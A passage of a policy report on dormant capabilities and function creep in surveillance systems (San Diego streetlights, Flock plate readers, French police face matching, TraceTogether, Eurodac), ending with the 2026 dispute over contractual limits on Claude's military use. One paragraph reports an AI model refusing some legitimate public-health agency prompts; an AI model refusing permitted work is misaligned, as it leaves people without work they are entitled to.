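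A deployer can prepare for emergencies without leaving a function that anyone could turn on by changing one setting. It could lock the function so that two people from different organizations must unlock it together, and the software could switch it off again after 72 hours unless both renewed it. This suits a function that staff can use without much practice. Face matching is harder to keep in reserve, because officers who have never used it may misread a weak match during an emergency.

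Separate versions also cost money, because the supplier has to test and repair each one and will pass the expense on to customers. If a version without face matching costs €100,000 a year to maintain (an invented figure), 100 councils could share it for €1,000 each, but two would pay €50,000 each. Small buyers therefore have a reason to order together. For a general-purpose model, filtering is cheap, but a second version is expensive because the developer would have to repeat the initial training.

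Removal can also take away useful functions. When the French gendarmerie ordered its units to uninstall BriefCam, they lost its search for vehicles and clothing along with facial recognition. In a general-purpose model, the losses may be harder to see. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more training text than necessary, and warn that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier work showing that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good material. Filtering individual tokens is meant to keep more of that material.

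Finally, an update can restore a function the supplier removed, just as one added facial recognition to BriefCam. If a provider replaced a filtered model with an unfiltered one, it would bring back in a day what 10,000 steps of further training had failed to restore. CNIL's alert would catch someone reactivating a known function, but might miss a new function with a different name. The council's contract could forbid the supplier to add functions without written consent, and council staff could first install each update on a spare machine and compare its menus with the current version's. Comparing menus would not reveal a change in the general-purpose model, so the model would need fresh tests.

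## Surveillance systems that grew beyond their approved purpose

A lock or a wide assessment is worthwhile only if deployers do go beyond the uses they approved. The seven cases below come from the United States, Europe and Singapore. In some, someone activated a function the system already had. In others, the equipment worked as before, but a new agency used the results, or the same agency used them for a new purpose. Only the cases of activation bear directly on whether to assess dormant capabilities, because an assessor could not have learned from a list of functions who would be searching the records years later.

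### San Diego's streetlights

On 13 December 2016, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to have GE Current, then part of General Electric, fit about 8,600 streetlights with energy-saving lamps and about 4,200 with sensors. Each sensor unit held cameras, microphones and instruments for measuring temperature and pressure. Software in the unit turned the recordings into anonymous codes, so a red Subaru was represented as a vehicle of a certain size travelling at a certain speed. According to the local public broadcaster KPBS, the council heard that the project would save energy and help with city planning.

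The council's papers did mention other uses. According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), the ordinance listed "public safety" as a purpose, alongside traffic control and parking. The contract's price list included an interface for retrieving photos and video from the lights. The office compares this interface to an app pre-installed on a phone. Voice of San Diego found that one page of the council's papers listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" among the available services, next to "Parking".

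A rough inventory of dormant capabilities therefore existed before the vote, but it made little difference. The hearings lasted only a few minutes, and councillors asked mostly about maintenance and the interest rate on the $30 million loan. Councillor Chris Cate remembered surveillance coming up at a staff briefing and being assured that the police could not get the raw footage.

San Diego police leaders began to realise in 2017 that they could use video from the city's streetlamp cameras to investigate crimes. That December, a white paper by Lorie Cosio Azar, a former manager of the streetlamp programme, predicted that the video would make it easier to identify and arrest criminals, according to the San Diego Reader. Police first requested footage in August 2018, 20 months after the city council approved the programme. Investigators were looking for video of a fatal fight downtown when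 they noticed a camera built into a streetlamp, the Los Angeles Times reported in *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). City Hall gave permission, and the police got the footage.

The police defended the new use by saying that the video had helped them solve more than 100 crimes, and they called the streetlights a "game changer". The video also cleared people, including a driver whom another motorist had wrongly blamed for a fatal collision. Of the first 246 cases in which the police asked for footage, 44 concerned homicide or attempted homicide and 79 concerned serious traffic incidents. Vandalism and illegal dumping made up 12, or about 5 per cent, so the police had mostly kept to serious cases.

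The police department also wrote its own rules for the streetlights, which it issued in March 2019, seven months after it first requested footage. The rules let the police chief decide who could watch the video. They barred facial recognition, number-plate recognition and zoom lenses, but allowed the department to connect the streetlights to gunshot detection and other video analysis. Two councillors who had voted for the project, Cate and Scott Sherman, learned about the police access only when journalists called them.

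Whether this was function creep depends on how one reads "public safety". The City Attorney's Office put the phrase in italics, implying that the council had approved police use from the start. But the phrase could equally mean safer crossings, and the police did not help choose where the cameras went. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, conceded that officials could have communicated "the change" better, which suggests that they saw police use as a change. Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of technology at the University of California San Diego, described the episode in a commentary for Voice of San Diego as "data creep", in which a technology's uses expand beyond those that justified it.

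Giving the police access to the video certainly activated a dormant capability. The cameras were already recording, and the units kept the video for five days before overwriting it. Genetec, whose services came with the original package, could already retrieve it. The police needed only permission and accounts. An assessor could have found all of this in the contract before the council voted.

San Diego could also easily have turned off video storage. Portland, Oregon, used the same hardware and software only for planning and kept no video. In November 2019, the City Attorney's Office told San Diego's councillors that they could do the same by setting the storage time to zero, so that the units sent out only anonymous codes. Changing that setting in 2016 would have protected residents' privacy with almost no effect on traffic planning, the declared use, though the police would have lost evidence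 in some murder cases.

Some items on the 2016 list did not come into use. KPBS reported that the microphones were still off after police had begun using the video. The City Attorney's Office later said the audio equipment could measure sound levels but did not capture speech.

In September 2020, the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras off until the city had rules for them, according to Cities Today. An ordinance followed in 2022, and a year later the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with built-in number-plate readers. They were among the first technologies to go through the new review, according to the City of San Diego's *SDPD receives City Council approval* (2023). This time the police were the declared users, and the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) gives the purpose as identifying and prosecuting offenders, deterring crime and protecting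 residents. Within five years, the city had gone from barring plate recognition on its streetlights to approving a system built around it. The second system was not a hidden activation, because the council had voted on that use.

San Diego's council ended the camera programme on 16 November 2026. *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026) reports that councillors voted 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy for using the cameras. They considered the two together because the city's contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not let it separate them. A council that wants to remove one function may therefore have to give up the whole system unless it has negotiated otherwise. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off such a network, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by PANA,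 which campaigned against the cameras.

### Face matching on British council cameras

Some British councils now own cameras much like those in the hypothetical traffic example. Suppliers market them as able to recognise faces and detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, published with *The Times* on 29 August 2026, reports, based on freedom of information requests, that Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. Other councils had the function but had not used it.

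North Tyneside council runs face-matching watchlists on all 193 of its cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston told the reporters that it had a watchlist on only one camera, in an office where residents get help with welfare benefits and other services. It said the list was used to spot people banned from the town hall. Preston's other 129 cameras have face matching enabled but no watchlist. Connecting them to one would probably require no new equipment, and the council already lets Lancashire Police view its live feeds during investigations.

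Preston said the technology helped it deter and detect crime, anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression. North Tyneside gave similar reasons, and an internal document also listed searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". Many of North Tyneside's cameras are in council housing blocks. Neither council consulted the public first. Helen Bell, a Green Party councillor in North Tyneside, said the council had talked about safety and cost but had not been clear about what kind of cameras these were.

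These cases show that councils switch on optional functions, but they are weaker evidence that systems grow beyond their approved purpose. Both councils bought or use their cameras to deal with crime and disorder, and face matching may have been part of the plan from the start. North Tyneside announced its cameras in March 2026, so at most a few months passed between the announcement and the use of watchlists. The interval in Preston is unclear.

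Outsiders, and perhaps some councils, have trouble telling which camera functions are on. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, but later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. They may have switched it off in between, or different officials may have understood the question differently. Whoever answered first may also have confused having the function with using it, which is easy to do when the function comes with the camera.

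More councils plan to use facial recognition. In September 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham announced live face matching at ten busy places, but its cameras were still not operating almost a year later. Harlow announced a network with facial recognition in June 2026. These councils have publicly declared the function in advance, so an assessment of the declared use alone would cover it.

### Facial recognition on French police phones

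TAJ, France's criminal records database, holds about nine million frontal portraits. The 2012 decree that created it allowed facial recognition, and the law lets specially authorised officers use the database during an investigation. In March 2026, Disclose reported that officers were photographing people in the street with their work phones and matching the faces against TAJ. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* summarises the findings and the response.

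Disclose spoke to six people in Paris, Marseille and Lyon whom officers had photographed over the previous four years, in some cases without consent and in some cases during identity checks at evictions and protests. Disclose says that French law does not allow officers to use facial recognition with the TAJ database during an identity check. It also cites a 2023 report by the national police inspectorate, which found that officers used the database "very frequently" for checks in the street. Queries rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024, but nobody can tell how many were illegal.

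*L'Essor de la Gendarmerie*, a newspaper for gendarmes, gave the gendarmerie's side. It described the tool as an aid to investigators and said that only officers with judicial powers could use it, and that they could use it to identify someone who had no papers or refused to show them. The newspaper therefore confirmed the practice that Disclose considers illegal, and the disagreement is about whether the law allows it. In December 2025, well after the searches began, the gendarmerie added a tool for monitoring access to its files.

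Disclose says the function arrived on phones in January 2022, while the gendarmes' newspaper says that a desktop version appeared in 2022 and the phone version only in 2025. The dates may differ because the police and the gendarmerie received the function at different times. Even by the earlier date, the database was nearly ten years old.

This case is partly one of activation. Face matching against TAJ was approved only for investigators working on a case. The interior ministry then added it to phones that officers already carried, so they no longer had to go back to the station to run a search. For this reason, La Quadrature du Net, which worked with Disclose, blames the ministry rather than individual officers. Assessors reviewing the phones as first issued could have asked which police databases the phones might later reach, and those reviewing the database could have asked which devices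 officers might one day use to search it.

### Flock's number-plate cameras

The American company Flock Safety runs more than 120,000 number-plate readers across the United States, according to Marlow's post for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). The cameras photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate, appearance, time and place. Police value them for finding missing people, stolen cars and suspects in violent crimes. Thousands of law enforcement agencies can share and search the records, so changing one town's settings can affect who across the country sees its residents' movements.

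In August 2024, while Mountain View, California, was trying out Flock's cameras, the company turned on a "nationwide" search setting for one camera without the police department's permission or knowledge, according to a statement by the city. The setting stayed on until November. During that time, several federal bodies searched the camera's data, including offices of the firearms bureau in Kentucky and Tennessee and an air force base in Virginia.

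Police chief Mike Canfield told the local newspaper that Flock did not announce the change when it began or when it ended. The department audited the system regularly but focused largely on searches, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). It took the department more than a year to find the setting. The city credits its own audit, which was under way when the newspaper requested public records, while the newspaper says the discovery followed its request. The department also found that a statewide search function had been on. Canfield lost confidence in Flock and turned the cameras off, according to the newspaper's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026).

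Mountain View is the clearest example of a switched-off function in the Flock record. A setting kept the function off until the provider changed it. As in the French BriefCam case, the deployer did nothing. A lock that only the police department could open would have prevented the change, while an assessment could only have warned the department to check.

In other cases, police put a system's existing functions to a new use. On 26 December 2025, the Georgia State Patrol ticketed a motorcyclist for holding a phone and noted on the ticket that a Flock camera had captured the offence. 404 Media's *Police Used Flock to Give a Man a Traffic Ticket* reproduces the wording. Six weeks earlier, Flock had stated publicly that its plate readers were "not used to enforce traffic violations", as EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out. Several police forces had told residents the same. El Paso, Texas,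 for example, described its cameras as investigative tools that did not issue tickets.

A State Patrol spokesperson called the ticket "a rare and unique circumstance", in which an image taken in connection with an expired registration happened to show a second offence. The ticket does not mention the registration. The motorcyclist wrote online that he went to court and the ticket was dropped. One ticket is weak evidence of a new practice. Nobody had to activate anything to issue it, because the camera took its usual picture and an officer noticed a phone. An assessor could have anticipated this by checking what a few sample images showed besides number plates.

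Flock has since changed its statement. The version of Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that the company updated in August 2026 still rules out facial recognition but omits the earlier words about traffic violations. EFF found six providers of traffic enforcement technology on Flock's list of partners. In Florida, one such partnership also adds plate reading to speed cameras. *Flock Wing License(s) Included*, a page on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, quotes RedSpeed's winning bid for a 2024 contract for speed cameras near schools in Hillsborough County. The price included licences for the Flock software that turns the cameras into plate readers. The sheriff's office bought both functions at once, so neither was dormant, but another customer could add the licence later to cameras it already had.

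Using license plate readers for immigration enforcement has caused more controversy than using them for traffic tickets. According to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025), Illinois passed a law in 2020 to use plate readers against shootings and carjackings on its expressways. In 2023, it banned sharing plate data for investigations into immigration status or out-of-state abortions. In August 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias's office announced that an audit of 12 local police agencies had found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had access to Illinois data. The office said that Flock Safety, a plate reader company, lacked proper safeguards and that its leaders had been unaware of its pilot project with the border agency, as the Wednesday Journal reported in *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025).

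The audit provides stronger evidence that the data reached a new user than that it was used for a new purpose. According to an Associated Press report included in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025), Giannoulias did not say that the border agency had been looking for immigration information. 404 Media says its reporting, based partly on search logs obtained from police, shows that officers have used Flock for immigration enforcement and to monitor protests. The logs are limited evidence because officers often gave no reason for a search. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies nationwide, citing confusion and concern about the purpose of the agencies' investigations.

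On 13 August 2026, Flock announced stricter controls. By 1 January, every police customer must use a tool that flags unusual searches, and officers must enter a case code before each search. Customers will be able to limit the types of offence for which outside agencies can search their data, which lets them block immigration searches. Flock also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. ABC13 Houston's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026) reports that many of the safeguards were previously optional. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide when to search. The offence filter presumably also depends on officers entering the true offence.

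Facial recognition is a possible but not established use of footage from Flock's cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said that the company will not add it to its devices. But *Surveillance Finds a Way* (Koebler, 2026) reports that another company, VIDIZMO, offers to run facial recognition on footage exported from Flock's platform, along with behaviour prediction and analysis of race and gender. In May 2026, a VIDIZMO salesperson pitched face matching on Flock and Axon data to a deputy police chief in Johnson City, Tennessee. Koebler does not report that the city bought it.

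Police could match faces in Flock footage even if Langley kept the promise exactly as worded. Any deployer that can export suitable images can do this, so an assessor who looked only at Flock's own menus would miss it. Flock also already offers less precise ways to find a person. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes searches in ordinary language, such as for a man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat. The company's denials concern its plate readers, but a town that buys several Flock products could easily assume the denials cover all of them.

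### New users for old records

In Singapore, police gained access to data that the government had promised to use only against COVID-19. The TraceTogether app, launched in March 2020, used Bluetooth signals to record which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could warn people who had met an infected person. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said the data was purely for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, another minister told parliament that police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

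The police needed no new law to obtain TraceTogether data, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand data they needed for an investigation. Balakrishnan admitted he had not thought of the code when he made the promise. The government said police had used the power on TraceTogether data once, in a murder case. It argued that denying police all access would be against the public interest when public safety was at stake. In February 2021, parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

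The app recorded encounters as it always had, and police wanted those records. An assessor could have predicted this problem without examining the software, by checking who had a legal right to demand the data. Having the app delete records would also have helped, since police can't demand data that has already been deleted.

EU lawmakers made each expansion of the Eurodac database openly. Regulation 2725/2000 set it up to compare asylum seekers' fingerprints, so that governments could determine which country should handle each application. It began operating in January 2003. Regulation 603/2013 let national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the prints when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, on the grounds that police needed the fullest information to fight them. That access started in July 2015. Police must first search other fingerprint databases and have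 reasonable grounds to think that Eurodac will help.

Fingerprint matching worked the same way for both groups of users, but people who had given their prints to claim asylum could now become leads in a criminal investigation. A further law, Regulation 2024/1358, adds facial images and lowers the minimum age for collecting data from 14 to six, starting on 12 June 2026. It also provides for face matching, a new capability that engineers had to build, so no inventory of the 2003 system would have included it. Foreseeing it in 2000 would have required predicting two decades of politics.

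The main change so far to France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance has been how long it runs. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed software to scan camera footage of large gatherings for certain events, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerously dense crowd. The law expressly banned facial recognition. It allowed the trial to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games ended.

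Parliament then voted to extend the trial into 2027 through a law on public transport safety. The Constitutional Council struck the extension down on 24 April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government included another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Supporters wanted more time to test the software. Keeping a temporary system running gives officials more chances to activate other functions, but using the same functions for longer does not count as activation.

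### The cases compared

The table separates the different Flock episodes, because only the one in Mountain View involved a switched-off function.

| Case | Approved purpose and later use | Time between | Who decided | What made it possible | Dormant function activated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego streetlights | Traffic, parking and energy; then police evidence | 20 months | Police, with City Hall's permission | Stored video and a retrieval service already in place | Yes |
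| British council cameras | Crime and disorder; face matching within that purpose | A few months at most in North Tyneside; unclear in Preston | The councils | A function the buyer can switch on | Yes, though perhaps planned from the start |
| French police phones | Face matching in investigations; then at street identity checks | Nearly 10 years by Disclose's date; about 13 by the gendarmes' newspaper's | Interior ministry and officers | An existing function made available on phones | Partly |
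| Flock, Mountain View | Local policing; then searches by federal bodies | Within the pilot | Flock | A search setting | Yes |
| Flock, Georgia | Serious crime and stolen vehicles; then a ticket for phone use | Six weeks after Flock's statement | State Patrol | A detailed picture | No |
| Flock, Illinois | State and local policing; then access by the border agency | Found two years after the 2023 ban | Flock | A new user | No |
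| TraceTogether | Contact tracing; then a murder investigation | Less than 10 months | Police | An older law that ministers had overlooked | No |
| Eurodac | Asylum claims; then serious crime; then faces | 12 years to police access, 23 to faces | EU lawmakers | New laws, users and data | No; engineers added face matching later |
| French Olympic cameras | Security at large events; then the same for longer | Extension sought within two years | Government and parliament | Proposed changes to the end date | No |

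## How far past cases predict later activation

Of the nine episodes in the table, three involved activating a dormant function and a fourth partly did. An assessor can't infer an activation rate of one in three from this, since journalists, campaigners and auditors wrote about these systems mostly because their use had changed. Systems whose use stays the same, such as a town's cameras that have only counted cars for ten years, are rarely reported.

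Let N be the number of deployed systems with a certain kind of dormant capability, p the share whose deployers activate it, and d the share of activations that outsiders hear about. The number of known cases is then:

K = N × p × d

An assessor needs to know what share of deployers activate a dormant function, but news reports give only the number of known cases, which is consistent with very different shares. Three known cases could come from 100 systems if 3 per cent of deployers activate the function and every activation becomes public. They could also come from 100 systems if 30 per cent do and one activation in ten becomes public, or from 10,000 systems if 0.03 per cent do and every activation becomes public.

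Looking only at known cases makes drift seem more common than it is, but some activations leave no record, which biases the estimate the other way. BriefCam's log did not show which function an officer had opened, and Mountain View's police took more than a year to find a changed setting. According to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024* (2025), a county sheriff's helicopter with an infrared camera assisted Seattle police in 134 incidents in 2024, but the office could not feasibly determine how often the crew had used the camera or its infrared setting.

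The same review covers pole-mounted cameras that Seattle's SWAT team uses to look into dangerous places before entering. The city approved them as cameras "without recording", but some have a recording function. Police reported 42 uses in 2024 and said the team keeps no recordings. The inspector general's office did not verify the department's statements for this review, but they were consistent with its earlier findings. The office had recommended that police either disclose the recording function in the surveillance impact report or disable it. That recommendation was still open in January 2025.

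### Attempts to follow systems over time

A better estimate of p would come from selecting a group of systems at approval, before anyone knows which will change, and following all of them for years. A limited search found no study that did this, and none that counted changes of purpose across a defined group.

Research on forensic DNA databases is the closest in subject. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) examine how and why function creep occurred, mainly in Norway's database, which had expanded considerably in September 2008. They draw on government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews, and describe the article as not "data-driven". It can help explain how a database grows, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

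Seattle's surveillance law comes closer in design. Every year the city auditor must review the approved surveillance technologies of departments other than the police, including whether patterns of use are changing and how often departments share the data. *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper and Alderson, 2024) covered six technologies. Departments rated each technology on six points, using a scale from 1 (no change since the previous year) to 4 (a change that needed the council's approval). All 36 ratings were 1.

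That result is weak evidence of stability. Three of the six entries, one for binoculars and spotting scopes and two for devices that measure electric current, covered equipment with little dormant capability. The auditors relied largely on the departments' own answers, although they also interviewed officials and checked some documents. Each rating measured change from the year before, so a system that changed a little every year, or a discrepancy that already existed, could go unnoticed. An earlier audit had recommended that the fire department amend its impact report to say that it shared dispatch data with a federal database. That recommendation was still pending when the department reported no change.

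Two weeks before the auditors published, the city's technology department decided that five of the six were not surveillance technologies after all. The auditors stopped following those five and closed the pending recommendations, which left only the transport department's traffic cameras.

Which technologies are tracked over time therefore depends on how officials classify new purchases. In the second quarter of 2025, Seattle reviewed 57 technologies and projects and classed two as surveillance, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025). One of those was exempt and the other fell under an existing impact report. The inspector general's yearly review of ten police technologies has a different bias, because it is meant for technologies that the office has reviewed before and considers lower risk. New or riskier ones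 get separate reviews.

### What small counts can settle

CNIL's checks on eight French communes, which found no use of facial recognition, are closer to what an assessor needs. Suppose the eight had been a random sample of communes with video analysis software, and a share p of all such communes used facial recognition. The chance of finding none in eight would be (1 − p)⁸. The highest rate that this result would leave plausible, by the usual 5 per cent standard, comes from solving:

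(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

If inspectors checked eight communes and found none using the function, the true rate of use could still be about 31 per cent. If one commune in ten used it, inspectors would find no use in eight checks about 43 per cent of the time.

| Random checks, all finding no use | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
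| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

In the earlier invented example, face matching was worth assessing if the chance of activation exceeded one in fifty. To show that the rate was below that threshold, a regulator would need 149 checks that all found no activation, and few regulators could carry out that many.

CNIL checked communes that already used this kind of software, not a random sample, so the result is weak evidence about French communes in general. It is better evidence of what deployers do with a function they already have, but some of these communes may not have had facial recognition. If only four did, the limit rises to 53 per cent. Any commune that CNIL visited after Disclose's article also had a strong reason to stop using the function before the inspectors arrived.

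The French interior ministry's units declared one activation among 29 licences with facial recognition. If we treat the licences as a random sample, the same method gives a plausible activation rate of about 0.2 to 15 per cent, a range that includes one in fifty. This range is too narrow, because the licences belonged to two forces under one ministry, and a single order from headquarters could affect many of them at once.

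An assessor also needs the chance of activation over the system's whole life, whereas an audit usually covers a year. If each deployer had a constant 3 per cent chance of activating a function each year, about 26 per cent would have done so after ten years. San Diego's police first asked for streetlight video 20 months after the council's vote, so an audit of the first year would have found no such requests.

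### Why systems drift

Since past cases give no usable rate of activation, an assessor has to look for features of the particular system that make activation more or less likely. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen warn against assuming that surveillance technologies spread by a logic of their own. They summarise Dahl and Sætnan as saying that creep happens partly because users are creative. In their own study of Denmark's DNA database, one expansion stalled because the people and organisations it depended on did not support it.

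The best-supported cause of later activation is that it takes little effort. San Diego already had the video and the means of retrieving it, and French officers already carried the phones. In Seattle, by contrast, a police spokesman told PubliCola that the department had not used its cameras to follow a person from one to the next, largely because doing so would be cumbersome with the current technology. The department had no explicit policy against it, so if that explanation is right, a software update that made tracking easy would remove the main barrier. The number of cameras may also grow, since a police official told The Urbanist that the department wanted footage from parks, libraries and other agencies.

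Providers switched on the capability in two of the clearest cases, BriefCam and Mountain View, so asking the deployer's staff about their plans would have revealed nothing.

There is less evidence that sunk investment leads to later activation. Officials may want to get more out of a system because they have paid for it, but it is hard to tell this motive from the fact that equipment already in place is cheap to use. Police and councils in the earlier cases defended new uses mainly by pointing to crimes they had solved or deterred. Past spending also does not always keep a system running. San Diego's council shut off its cameras and plate readers despite a contract worth nearly $12 million.

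Emergencies seem to contribute to later activation in more than one way. Riots in France and a threat cited by Seattle's mayor led to the use of idle functions. In Singapore, the pandemic produced the records that police later wanted.

A change of government can expand or shrink a system. Dahl and Sætnan thought that the DNA database for England and Wales, then considered a world leader, might show where others were heading. Skinner and Wienroth recount in *Was this an ending* that, three years later, a coalition government reported destroying about 7,753,000 samples associated with the UK's national DNA database. Ministers described this as a step towards implementing the new Protection of Freedoms Act. An assessor who had expected the earlier growth to continue at the same rate would have been wrong.

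Vague purposes make new uses easier to justify, as the words "public safety" did in San Diego. They also make changes in use harder to count. If a council approves cameras for "improving the town", almost any later use fits that purpose, so a survey of changed purposes would record the system as stable even if its uses had changed.

| Proposed cause | What an assessor can check before approval | What stays unknown |
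|---|---|---|
| Low cost of activation | The steps, the price and whose consent is needed | Whether a later version will make it easier |
| Provider updates | Who installs them and whether the contract restricts new functions | What the provider will add |
| Sunk investment | The length of the contract and the cost of leaving it | Whether officials would accept that cost |
| Emergencies | Planned events and any written conditions for emergency use | When officials will decide that the conditions are met |
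| Change of government | Election dates, and whether limits are in law or only in policy | Who will win and what they will want |
| Vague purposes | The wording of the approval | How later officials will read it |

Low activation cost, update terms and vague wording are all visible in the product or the paperwork. They aren't yet proven predictors, though, because the evidence for them comes mostly from systems that did drift. Suppose 80 per cent of those systems had a vague purpose. If 80 per cent of stable systems had one too, vagueness would tell the assessor nothing. If only 20 per cent did, finding a vague purpose would raise an initial estimate of 3 per cent to about 11 per cent. (These figures are invented, as nobody seems to have collected the real ones for stable systems.)

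### A dispute over a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has most of these features by design, and the limit on how a deployer uses it is often a contract clause. In 2026, such a clause led to a public dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used versions made for national security work. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment,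 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. On this view, a limit of "lawful use" would still allow a great deal of surveillance.

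Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, an America First Policy Institute statement, Thayer (2026) argued that a military that depends on a supplier faces uncertainty if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

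After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August, the district court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority considered the designation reasonable and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of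 War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

The most useful finding for an assessor is that the limits were weak. The district court called them purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. The limits were therefore close to a written instruction in the earlier ranking of locks. The Department could have ignored the clause without Anthropic finding out, yet it spent months negotiating to have the clause removed, which suggests that a contractual limit can still matter to a deployer.

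Training can restrict a model more directly, but it can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A similar refusal during a military operation could be much more serious, even if the supplier had no way to interfere remotely.

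The dispute also complicates the earlier worry that suppliers will unlock a function for any customer that pays. Anthropic had an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million and still refused. It told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, although Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. In its April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court noted some evidence that the refusal had benefited the company financially, including Amodei's remark to staff that its app had reached second place in the app store. A supplier with many other customers may be able to refuse one large buyer, but a small camera company might not.

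### Where the comparison with surveillance systems fails

The Department asked for wider use openly and in writing, and both sides argued about the change in public before it happened. Function creep, as Koops defines it, instead depends on people failing to notice how much has changed. The dispute was also about permission, and the public statements and the court's account do not show the Department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The case is therefore evidence that a deployer wanted fewer limits, which is weaker than evidence that it activated a capability.

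The two cases also differ in who set the limits. In San Diego, elected councillors approved a purpose, and the police went beyond what some councillors had understood it to be. In the Anthropic case, a private company set the limits, and the government objected that decisions about military force belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Someone who wants councils to control their police could consistently side with the government, or could side with Anthropic because Congress had not yet written rules for this kind of surveillance.

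Updates also work differently. BriefCam's new function arrived in software that officers already had. According to the district court, a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. The Department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it for operational use, which gives assessors a regular opportunity to look for new abilities. However, the tests compare the model's answers with those of people and earlier models, and may not cover how its use would affect people under surveillance.

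This dispute became public because the supplier refused, so the selection problem remains. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A vendor that quietly accepts "all lawful uses" gives reporters and courts little to examine. In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put that wording into every Department contract for AI services. Counting the contracts that now contain it would show how often suppliers give up their limits, but not how often anyone then uses a model in ways those limits ruled out.

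## How assessors can list dormant functions in a finished product

An assessor can usually find the dormant functions in a finished product such as a camera system, because most of them are named, listed in a menu and described in a manual. The assessor needs a different approach for the general-purpose model in the council's package.

### Where to look

The assessor should first record the exact version of every installed copy, because copies of the same product can have different functions, as the French forces' copies of BriefCam did.

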